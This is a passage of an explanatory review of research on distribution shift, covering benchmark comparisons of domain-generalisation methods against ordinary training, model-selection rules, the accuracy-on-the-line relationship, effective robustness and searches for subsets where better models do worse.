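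Son and colleagues tested this dependence by training CLIP to forget DomainNet, a collection of images that includes photographs, sketches and paintings. They trained it until its features for those images resembled its features for random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the ordinary training. Existing robust fine-tuning methods did significantly worse when they started from the model trained to forget. Part of that decline may reflect general damage, because the forgetting also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 52.0% to 48.8%. But the much larger loss on sketches suggests that protecting pretrained features helps mainly when those features already cover the new domain.

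Training on varied inputs also doesn't fix concept shift. If two hospitals define a case of pneumonia differently, a model trained on the first hospital's labels still needs labels from the second to learn its definition, even if the model's features are excellent for both.

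## Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

Researchers who propose a new method for distribution shift usually report that it beats ordinary training. But they choose the datasets, the network and how much they tune the baseline, and a badly tuned baseline is easy to beat. Several large studies have since rerun many of these methods under equal conditions, and most of the gains shrank or vanished. The methods may not work, or the tests may not contain the kind of shift they were built for.

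### A contest with equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ordinary training (ERM) with 13 specialised methods on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of altered digits, and the other five contain photographs or artwork, including PACS, DomainNet and the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. Each domain in a dataset was left out in turn, and networks trained on the rest were tested on it. Every method used the same network and data augmentation, and was tried with 20 random draws of its settings. Running the whole study three times meant training 58,000 networks.

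The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains for five of the methods, under three rules for choosing the settings.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

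Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. CORAL, which trains features to have the same mean and covariance in every domain, had the highest average under all three rules. The paper also says that no method beat ERM by more than one point. That is true in the first and last columns, but CORAL led by 1.8 points in the middle one. Group DRO treated each training domain as a group.

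The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On the five datasets of photographs and artwork, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%. SWAD later improved on this published result. Older papers often compared a new method with a version of ERM that used a smaller network or had less tuning, which made ERM look weaker than it was.

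Many of the results are near-ties partly because most of the methods become ordinary training at some setting, such as a penalty weight of zero, and a random search over settings can land close to it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also caution that their negative result applies only to the conditions they tested.

### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

The three columns use different rules for choosing settings such as the penalty weight and learning rate. The obvious data for that choice would be labelled examples from the target, but these are unavailable by definition. Suppose a developer must decide whether to turn Colored MNIST images grey before training. A network trained on the coloured images follows colour, which is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but 10% in the test domain. A network trained on grey images has to use shape, which is right 75% of the time.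 The three rules work as follows.

1. **Training-domain validation.** Hold back part of each training domain and pick the setting with the highest accuracy on those parts. Colour scores 85% and grey scores 75%, so the developer keeps the colours.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Train on all the training domains but one, test on the one left out, repeat for each domain and average. A network trained on either domain follows colour and is right 90% or 80% of the time on the other. The average is 85% again, and the developer keeps the colours.
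3. **Test-domain validation, or the "oracle".** Hold back part of the test domain. Colour scores 10% and grey scores 75%, so the developer turns the images grey.

Only the oracle leads to the right choice, and nobody can use it for a domain that is really unseen. Leaving a domain out helps when one training domain exposes the shortcut. In the cow-and-camel example, a network trained on country A relies on the background and is right 70% of the time in country B, while one trained on country B relies on shape and is right 80% of the time in country A. Their average is 75%, and a network scores 80% if the developer removes the backgrounds, so leaving a domain out would favour removing them. Training-domain validation would favour keeping them, because the background is right 82.5% of the time in the pooled data. But when there are only two domains, leaving one out gives methods like IRM a single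 domain to train on, and these methods work by comparing domains.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on the test domain is a form of overfitting to that domain. On Colored MNIST, the best colour-only rule for the test domain is to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. Oracle selection would favour this rule over shape because it is right 90% of the time in the test domain, although it is right only 10% to 20% of the time in the other two. DomainBed limits this overfitting by checking test-domain accuracy only once per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training. Even so, oracle selection raised ERM's average accuracy by 2.1 points, more than any method's lead over ERM. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test domain, but copied the baseline from a paper that hadn't, could therefore report a two-point gain even if the new method were no better than the baseline.

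The selection rule can also hide a real effect. On Colored MNIST, averaged over the three possible test domains, IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5% with training-domain validation. With the oracle, IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, during training, versions of a network with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain. It attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation data, which lead to poor versions being selected and may make DomainBed's figures for some methods too low. That is plausible for Colored MNIST, but on the other datasets the specialised methods had no clear lead even with the oracle.

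### Shifts from real applications

DomainBed's datasets are somewhat artificial, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would probably label a few. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets from applications where the shift arises naturally. One is Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals. Another, iWildCam, has 203,029 pictures from 323 camera traps and is scored by macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones. The researchers chose settings using labelled data from domains in neither the training set nor the test set, such as a further group of cameras. Unlike the oracle method, this doesn't leak information from the test domains, but it requires additional labelled domains, which a developer might prefer to train on.

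| Dataset and score | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | CORAL, shifted | IRM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 92.2 (average) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The specialised methods didn't close the gap at new hospitals or new cameras, and IRM did much worse than ERM on the animal photos. The hospital scores are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between repeated runs of ERM, so the order of the methods there means little. Specialised methods did help on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 14 points. The shift in that dataset is in the proportions of known groups, which Group DRO was designed to handle. IRM and CORAL also improved on ERM, but Koh and colleagues attribute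 this to their versions of these methods sampling the rare groups more often.

A gap between two test scores can also exaggerate the effect of a shift. In another dataset, models have to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields, and the heads are harder to tell apart where they grow close together, so a model might do worse in a new country even if it had trained there. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included the test countries. It scored 63.3% on them, compared with 49.6% for the model that had never seen them, so the shift accounts for about 14 points. The table's figures for Camelyon17 and iWildCam don't have this control. The control matters less for iWildCam, because its cameras were assigned to the sets at random.

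WILDS can't show how often real shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets where the shift caused no appreciable drop.

### Does the best method depend on the shift?

An average over seven datasets could hide a method's strength on one kind of shift. To check for this, Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ERM on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where it scored above ERM's margin of error and lost a point for each where it scored below. No method beat ERM on both groups of datasets. Three beat it on diversity shift but fell behind on correlation shift, while risk extrapolation and Group DRO did the reverse.

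This pattern is weaker than it looks. ERM's margin on PACS was 0.0, so two methods earned a point there by scoring 81.6% to ERM's 81.5%. Risk extrapolation and Group DRO lead on correlation shift only because of Colored MNIST. IRM did best on Colored MNIST, with 60.2% to ERM's 29.9%, but on a version of CelebA it scored 85.4% to ERM's 87.2%. Ye and colleagues used the oracle on both datasets, so poor model selection can't easily explain IRM's lower score on CelebA. On NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, IRM and ERM were within each other's margins.

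The study also shows how much the rest of the set-up matters. ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17, and the other 15 methods scored between 91.2% and 95.5%. Koh and colleagues had measured 70.3% for ERM with a different network and different training settings.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, controlled the shift more closely. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets whose images have known attributes, such as shape and colour. In the training data, an attribute was correlated with the label, some of its values were rare, or some were missing. In the test data, all combinations of attribute and label were equally common.

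Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to change one attribute and keep the others. When some attribute values were rare in the training data, pretraining on ImageNet did best. When some were missing entirely, pretraining and standard augmentation did best overall, although pretraining didn't help on Camelyon17. Methods that train for invariance helped in some cases, domain-adversarial training most of all, but they were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

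The same technique could help or harm, depending on the dataset. Randomly changing the colours was essential on two datasets of artificial objects but harmful on the tissue images. On one dataset of simple shapes, every method generalised perfectly to values missing from the training data when the task was to name the colour, but not when it was to name the shape.

Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress over ERM, but the two results conflict less than this suggests. The large gains in the later study came mostly from pretraining and augmentation, and ERM already used both in DomainBed on every dataset except the digits. Wiles and colleagues also mostly chose settings using validation data that matched the test distribution, which few developers would have.

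### Specialised methods that won in 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They tested ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets, giving each method its default settings and ten random draws, and selected models by training-domain validation. After training 7,402 networks, they concluded that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements and that none is consistently best. For example, MBCD had the highest average for recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, with 64.9% to ERM's 59.8%, but came last at diagnosing motor faults.

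Their results for one method, MOOSA, look better than "marginal". It gives the network extra tasks, such as predicting the features of one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several kinds. With several training domains, MOOSA's average accuracy was 1.0 to 8.3 points higher than ERM's in all ten combinations of task and inputs. The largest gain was in recognising motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. A network trained on the target conditions scored 99.9%, so most of the gap between it and ERM remained.

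MOOSA's lead in all ten combinations is hard to explain by luck, even though picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results overstates its advantage and the combinations share datasets. But the lead is weak evidence that learning invariant features helps, because MOOSA's extra tasks don't compare domains. JAT, which trains features that can't be used to identify the domain, beat ERM by only one point on the motors.

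In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a model for tabular data that adds up smooth curves, each of which depends on one or two columns. They cut connected regions, chosen to make prediction hard, out of the middle of 40 datasets and used them as test sets. Their model lost significantly less accuracy on these regions than LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees (p = 0.006). The model's assumption of smoothness suited this shift, because a smooth curve can bridge a gap in the data if the true relation is also smooth. The study covers only diversity shift, and both models were trained in the ordinary way.

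### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between the training domains push even ERM towards the stable relation. Their main example has a target $y$ with a cause $z_1$ and an effect $z_2$. Let $b$ be the variance of the noise in $y$, and $c$ the variance of the noise that separates $z_2$ from $y$. If $b$ is the same in every domain and $\bar c$ is the average of $c$ over equally large domains, a regression on the pooled data gives the effect the weight

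$$w_2 = \frac{b}{b+\bar c}$$

With $b=1$ and three domains in which $c$ is 1, 2 and 3, the weight is 0.33. With thirty domains in which $c$ runs from 1 to 30, the weight falls to 0.06, and the model relies almost entirely on the cause.

However, only the average of $c$ appears in the formula, so thirty identical domains with $c=15.5$ would also give 0.06. The effect loses its weight because it is a noisier clue, whether or not there is any shift between domains. The same applies to Zheng and Teng's test on Colored MNIST, which replaced training domains with colour matches of 90% and 80% with domains at 90% and 50%. That lowers the average match from 85% to 70%, below the 75% reliability of shape, so ERM gets a lower training error by relying more on shape than on colour.

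Their theorems also require at least $2e^{\alpha}+1$ training domains, where $\alpha$ limits how far apart any two domains are. That is more than three for any positive $\alpha$, but PACS has only three once the test domain is set aside. The theorems therefore can't explain why ERM does well on PACS.

A simpler explanation is that most of these datasets contain no misleading clue strong enough for a model to rely on it instead of the right one. In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that, except in Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably doesn't change how they relate to their labels. ERM then mainly needs features that work in the new domain, and pretraining can supply many of those.

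### An experiment to separate the two readings

The evidence that the tests are at fault is strongest for Group DRO. It made little difference or did harm where the domains were hospitals or cameras, but it clearly beat ordinary training on CivilComments and Waterbirds, where the rare groups were known. A proof that many benchmarks don't stress spurious correlations, discussed in the next section, also supports this explanation. For IRM, the evidence suggests that the method itself is weak. It lost to ERM on CelebA even with the oracle, and its penalty has the flaws described earlier.

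A direct test would vary the strength of the shortcut and keep everything else the same. Researchers could paste animals onto chosen backgrounds to build two training sets, each with two domains. In the strong-shortcut set, the background would match the animal 95% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other, averaging 82.5%. In the weak-shortcut set, the rates would be 85% and 60%, averaging 72.5%. Shape would predict the animal correctly 80% of the time in every domain, while the background would match only 10% of the time in the test domain. ERM should follow shape in the weak-shortcut set, leaving no room for a specialised method to improve accuracy. In the strong-shortcut set, ERM should follow the background, and a method that works could raise test accuracy from 10% to 80%.

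If a method matches ERM on the weak shortcut and beats it on the strong one, then benchmarks with weak shortcuts have understated its benefit. If it only matches ERM on both, while a network trained on random backgrounds reaches 80%, the method doesn't work. The researchers should also choose the settings in three ways: on the training domains, on a separate labelled domain, and on the test domain. If a method beats ERM only when its settings are chosen on the test domain, its objective is useful, but developers can't yet take advantage of it.

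Galstyan and colleagues split a model's error in a new domain into four parts, which could help to explain why a method fails. The model may underfit its training data. Its features may fail to separate the classes in the new domain, or may separate them in a different place than in the training domain. Or a classifier that works in both domains may exist, but training may have produced a different one. In the last case, the features are already good enough, and refitting the final layer would take less computation than retraining the whole model.

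## Does better accuracy on familiar data mean better accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Better accuracy on familiar data often comes with better accuracy on unfamiliar data, but not always. In the ImageNet replication, the models that did best on the old images mostly did best on the new ones too. But a replication is a mild shift, and in the cow-and-camel example, the rule that is more accurate on familiar data is less accurate on unfamiliar data. If the relationship were reliable, developers could expect to make models more robust by improving the ordinary test score, and would have little need for special methods.

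### A straight line across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They then plotted each model's accuracy on a test set from its training distribution against its accuracy on test sets from other distributions.

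Both axes again use the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, which converts accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% to 0, 1 and 2. Unlike raw accuracy, this scale has no upper limit, and the points follow a line much more closely on it. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
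| CIFAR-10 | A second replication, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

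Changing a model's size or regularisation, stopping its training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 images only moved it along the same line. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, those fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, while those fine-tuned on the camera-trap images followed a different one.

ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without any CIFAR-10 training also showed a linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new images, separate from that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the same accuracy on the old images, their accuracy fell less on the new ones, but it still fell. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the new images being harder.

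Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals, networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Accuracy on familiar data was also a poor predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar data for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise and for a different split of the camera-trap data.

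### Effective robustness

Where the line holds, a new method can raise accuracy under shift just by raising ordinary accuracy. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness in 2020. It is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary score. In the ImageNet replication, the line in raw percentages is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

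Suppose a model scores 75% on the original images and 66% on the new ones. The line predicts 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63.05% on the new images, so the model's effective robustness is about 3 points. A second model scores 80% and 68%. The line predicts 68.6%, so its effective robustness is −0.6 points. The second model is still the better choice for the new images, because it gets more of them right.

A model can even gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. A model with 80% accuracy on familiar data and 68.6% on unfamiliar data is exactly on the line. If it is made to answer at random on a fifth of all images, its accuracies fall to about 64% and 54.9%. The line predicts only 50.9% on unfamiliar data for a model with 64% on familiar data, so the model's effective robustness rises from zero to 4 points. Miller and colleagues mention this trick as an easy way to get above the line. They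 recommend reporting both accuracies, which keeps the trick from misleading readers.

They also cite evidence that special robustness methods did not rise above the line on the satellite images or another set of object photographs, as Schmidt describes for ImageNet-V2.

### Why the accuracies might follow a line

The error bounds from domain adaptation don't predict a line. They limit how far apart the two accuracies can be, and a cloud of points could satisfy them just as well. Miller and colleagues therefore analysed a simple case that does produce one. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then right with probability

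$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

The shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$ and the standard deviation by $\gamma$, and moves the mean by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

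The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on the classifier, but it is tiny in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta/\|\theta\|$ is typically about 0.003. If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9% for one classifier and from 84.1% to 75.8% for another, whatever features they use.

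The line disappears if the shift adds more noise to some features than to others, relative to their original variation. Suppose two classifiers each use a single feature. In the first, each class average is 2 units from the boundary and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, the distance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Both classifiers are right 97.7% of the time. If a new camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 92% and the second's to 58%. This effect may explain the poor fit for random grain. When Miller and colleagues gave the added noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

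Mania and Sra offer another explanation, which doesn't assume normal distributions. According to the summary in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a line appears when inputs are about as likely after the shift as before and a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong.

Both explanations assume that no shortcut fails. The first assumes that the shift has a random direction, unrelated to what the models have learned. But when a spurious correlation reverses, the shift is in a direction that some models use heavily, and those models lose the most accuracy. The shape rule violates the second explanation's condition about weaker models, because it is right about cows on sand, where the more accurate background rule is wrong. So these theories explain why there is a line when no shortcut fails, but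 they aren't evidence that shortcuts rarely fail.

### Rising and falling lines in the same data

The cow-and-camel data can produce either pattern, depending on which models a researcher plots. Suppose a model follows the background on a share $r$ of pictures and the shape on the rest. Its accuracies are then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 80 + 15r, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{use}} = 80 - 70r$$

For each point of accuracy that models gain on the training distribution, they lose 4.7 points in use, so models with different values of $r$ form a falling line. Models that ignore the background and guess whenever they can't identify the shape form a rising line, from 50% on both distributions to 80% on both.

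Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed falling lines, where accuracy on unfamiliar data drops as accuracy on familiar data rises, because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each. They retrained each layer from ten new starting points, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, the models retrained for different numbers of passes formed a falling line, although their accuracies on familiar data were close together.

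To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushes each member to rely on different features. As these models' accuracy on familiar data increased, their accuracy at the new hospital rose up to a point and then fell. When the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical cloud and the downward trends were no longer visible.

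They also found that higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data in four of five further datasets. In one of the four, the task is to sort abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, and the unfamiliar abstracts come from a different period than the training data. The result is less surprising for Waterbirds, another of the four, because its makers deliberately built in a shortcut.

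These results show that a trade-off can occur in real data, but not how often, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception, and few developers would train 24 deliberately different last layers. The criticism of how people select models applies more widely. Researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary accuracy can't discover that a slightly less accurate one would have been more robust. Training-domain validation, the most common selection rule in comparisons of specialised methods, selects models this way.

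Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause a falling line, even without a shortcut. The earlier example of camera grain, based on the formulas of Mallinar and colleagues, shows one way this can happen. Going from 200 to 1,000 training examples lowers the extra error on familiar data from 0.052 to 0.020 but raises it on grainy images from 0.15 to 0.51, because the larger set contains more label errors for the model to store.

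### Tests that reward the shortcut

Even a shift that weakens a spurious correlation may not reveal which models depend on it. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of training images and 90% of images in a new test set. A model that relies on the background scores 90% on the new test, while one that relies on shape scores 80%. Across the models in between, accuracy on the new test rises with accuracy on familiar data, so a method that stops a model from using the background appears to make it worse.

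Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive general conditions under which a shift can reliably show whether a model depends on spurious correlations. One such condition, from the earlier workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the spurious correlation reverses or becomes a weak enough signal in the new data. Under the 2025 paper's conditions, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift should not have a strong positive correlation. They do on most of the leading benchmarks, so the researchers call those benchmarks misspecified for testing whether models depend on spurious correlations.

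Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. The model will do well at a second hospital if most patients there also have tubes, but it will still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The article also reports that in many of the image datasets the team checked in DomainBed and WILDS, models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too.

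This helps explain why the specialised methods in the previous section rarely beat ordinary training. But a benchmark without a rising line isn't necessarily suitable, since random grain can break the line even when no shortcut is involved. A benchmark with a rising line can still fairly test average accuracy for someone whose own data resemble it.

### Searching for images where better models do worse

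A rising line over a whole test set can hide a falling one over part of it. In the example with a 90% match, accuracy on the mismatched tenth of the pictures falls from 80% to zero as models rely more on the background. Here anyone can pick out the mismatched pictures, but in most datasets nobody knows which clue to look for. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect that searches for such a subset automatically:

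1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution.
2. Run every model on every example in the shifted test set and record whether it is right.
3. Set aside 20% of the models for tuning the search and 20% for the final evaluation.
4. Choose a subset size $S$ and give each test example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Using only the remaining 60% of the models, adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

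$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

5. Keep the selected examples and compute the correlation again on the models set aside for the final evaluation.

The first term is the correlation, across models, between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. It ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a line that slopes down, to 1, when they lie exactly on a line that slopes up. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size.

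The largest effect was on chest X-rays. The models learned from four public collections to tell X-rays with any abnormality from those without, and the shifted test set was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. The correlation was 0.86 across all of these images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

The next table gives, for each test set, the largest subset with a negative trend, which the researchers define as a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The figures come from the paper's detailed results, where the correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46 instead of −0.60. The last two columns are controls, described below.

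| Shifted test set | Correlation, all examples | Largest negative subset | Correlation there | Random examples, same number | Hardest examples, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS, everyday photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
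| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Camera traps, one new location | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The whole-set correlations for Camelyon17 are high, although Miller and colleagues found no clear trend on that dataset. The two studies trained different collections of models, so the disagreement is another sign that the pattern depends on the models as well as the data.

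### Would such a search always succeed?

A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a falling line in pure noise. The random subsets show that a smaller test set alone doesn't produce such a line, but they don't rule out that the search did.

The negative correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data also appears in the models set aside for the final evaluation. The search never used these models, which suggests that it did not merely exploit quirks of particular models. Similar models might share the same quirks, so Salaudeen and colleagues also selected chest X-rays using some families of networks and evaluated the selection on others. The negative correlation was weaker but remained. The search failed to find a large subset of PACS with a negative correlation, so it does not produce one from every dataset.

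The examples that the most models get wrong serve as a control for difficulty. If OODSelect had only picked hard images, these examples should show the same correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. For most subset sizes, their correlation was near zero or positive. But for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays it was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect picked, so difficulty may account for part of the effect there.

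Two of the negative results depend on a few extreme models. When the researchers ranked the models instead of using their exact scores, the correlation was positive for the largest subsets of PACS (0.35) and of hospital 5 (0.28). It stayed negative for the others.

The size of a subset can also be misleading, because better models may do worse on only a few of its images. Suppose all models do equally well on 60 of 100 images, and better models do better on 30 and worse on 10. Without the 30, the correlation on the remaining 70 images is close to −1, although only 10 of them cause it. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, even if the line is almost flat. So the chest X-ray result doesn't mean that better models do worse on 55,000 individual images.

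Wrong labels are another possible cause. If an X-ray that shows an abnormality is labelled "no finding", a better model is more likely to recognise the abnormality and so be marked wrong. Models set aside for the final evaluation would show the same trend, so checking them can't rule out wrong labels as the cause.

One result counts against wrong labels as the main explanation. Among models like CLIP, which classified the images without being trained on these tasks, those that were more accurate on the original data also tended to be more accurate on the selected images, with correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels caused most of the effect, the better of these models should also have appeared to do worse on the selected images. But these models may have seen some of the public datasets during pretraining.

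The selected images seem to have something in common, since subsets of different sizes overlapped more than they would by chance. At the new camera location, the selected pictures included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones looked more like the training pictures. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for "other" conditions of the lining of the lung, compared with 61% of the whole set. That difference is statistically significant but small, and it doesn't identify the misleading feature the models relied on.

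In the abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues say that a positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, while in the preprint they say it "often" is. The conference wording fits the evidence better, because they searched only seven test sets and the clues behind most of the subsets remain unknown.

### Does success on one unfamiliar test predict success on another?

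A model above the line on one shifted test set might have learned the task well in general, or it might suit only that test. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues investigated this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned several sizes of two open model families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from either MultiNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI, and then tested the models on seven other datasets. The table shows some results for the largest models fine-tuned on SNLI. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

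| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MultiNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

Which model looks better depends on the test set. OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail, which uses science questions, but 20 points lower on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words.

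Two test scores can also rise together just because the model is improving at the familiar task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several points during fine-tuning. For each test set $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score on it from the familiar score. The remainder at time $t$,

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{familiar}})$$

is much like effective robustness, except that it compares stages of one model's training instead of different models. They then computed the correlation between the remainders for each pair of test sets.

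The correlations followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations didn't become stronger in larger models. This is a good reason to use several shifted test sets, but weaker evidence that robustness is always specific to one test, because many of the scores were close to 50%. When a model is nearly guessing, the remainders are mostly noise, which we wouldn't expect to be correlated across test sets. The study also covers only one kind of task, and its models are small by the standards of 2026.

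### What would settle the matter

The disagreement is partly about how often shortcuts fail in practice, which can't be determined from existing benchmarks because researchers chose them for other reasons. A better study would sample real cases at random, such as hospitals that are about to adopt a diagnostic model. Before seeing any results, the researchers would choose a set of models that differ in both accuracy and the features they use, and name the patient groups to examine. If accuracy on unfamiliar data rose with accuracy on familiar data in nearly all cases, within the groups as well as overall, improving ordinary accuracy would be a sound general strategy. If it fell in many cases, developers would need labelled data from each new hospital to choose a model. A later section discusses two things that bear on this choice, the tabular-data benchmark WhyShift and the use of agreement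 between models to predict accuracy without labels.

The OODSelect subsets need a different test. Researchers could run the search on half of the chest X-rays, train a classifier to recognise the selected ones from the image alone, and apply it to the other half. If better models also did worse on the images the classifier picked from the second half, the subset would be a recognisable kind of X-ray rather than a list of particular images. Radiologists could then relabel a sample to check for wrong labels. If the labels were correct and the images shared a visible clue, such as a chest tube, researchers could remove it from copies of the images to see whether it caused the errors.

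## Does web-scale pretraining generalise, or has it seen the test domains?

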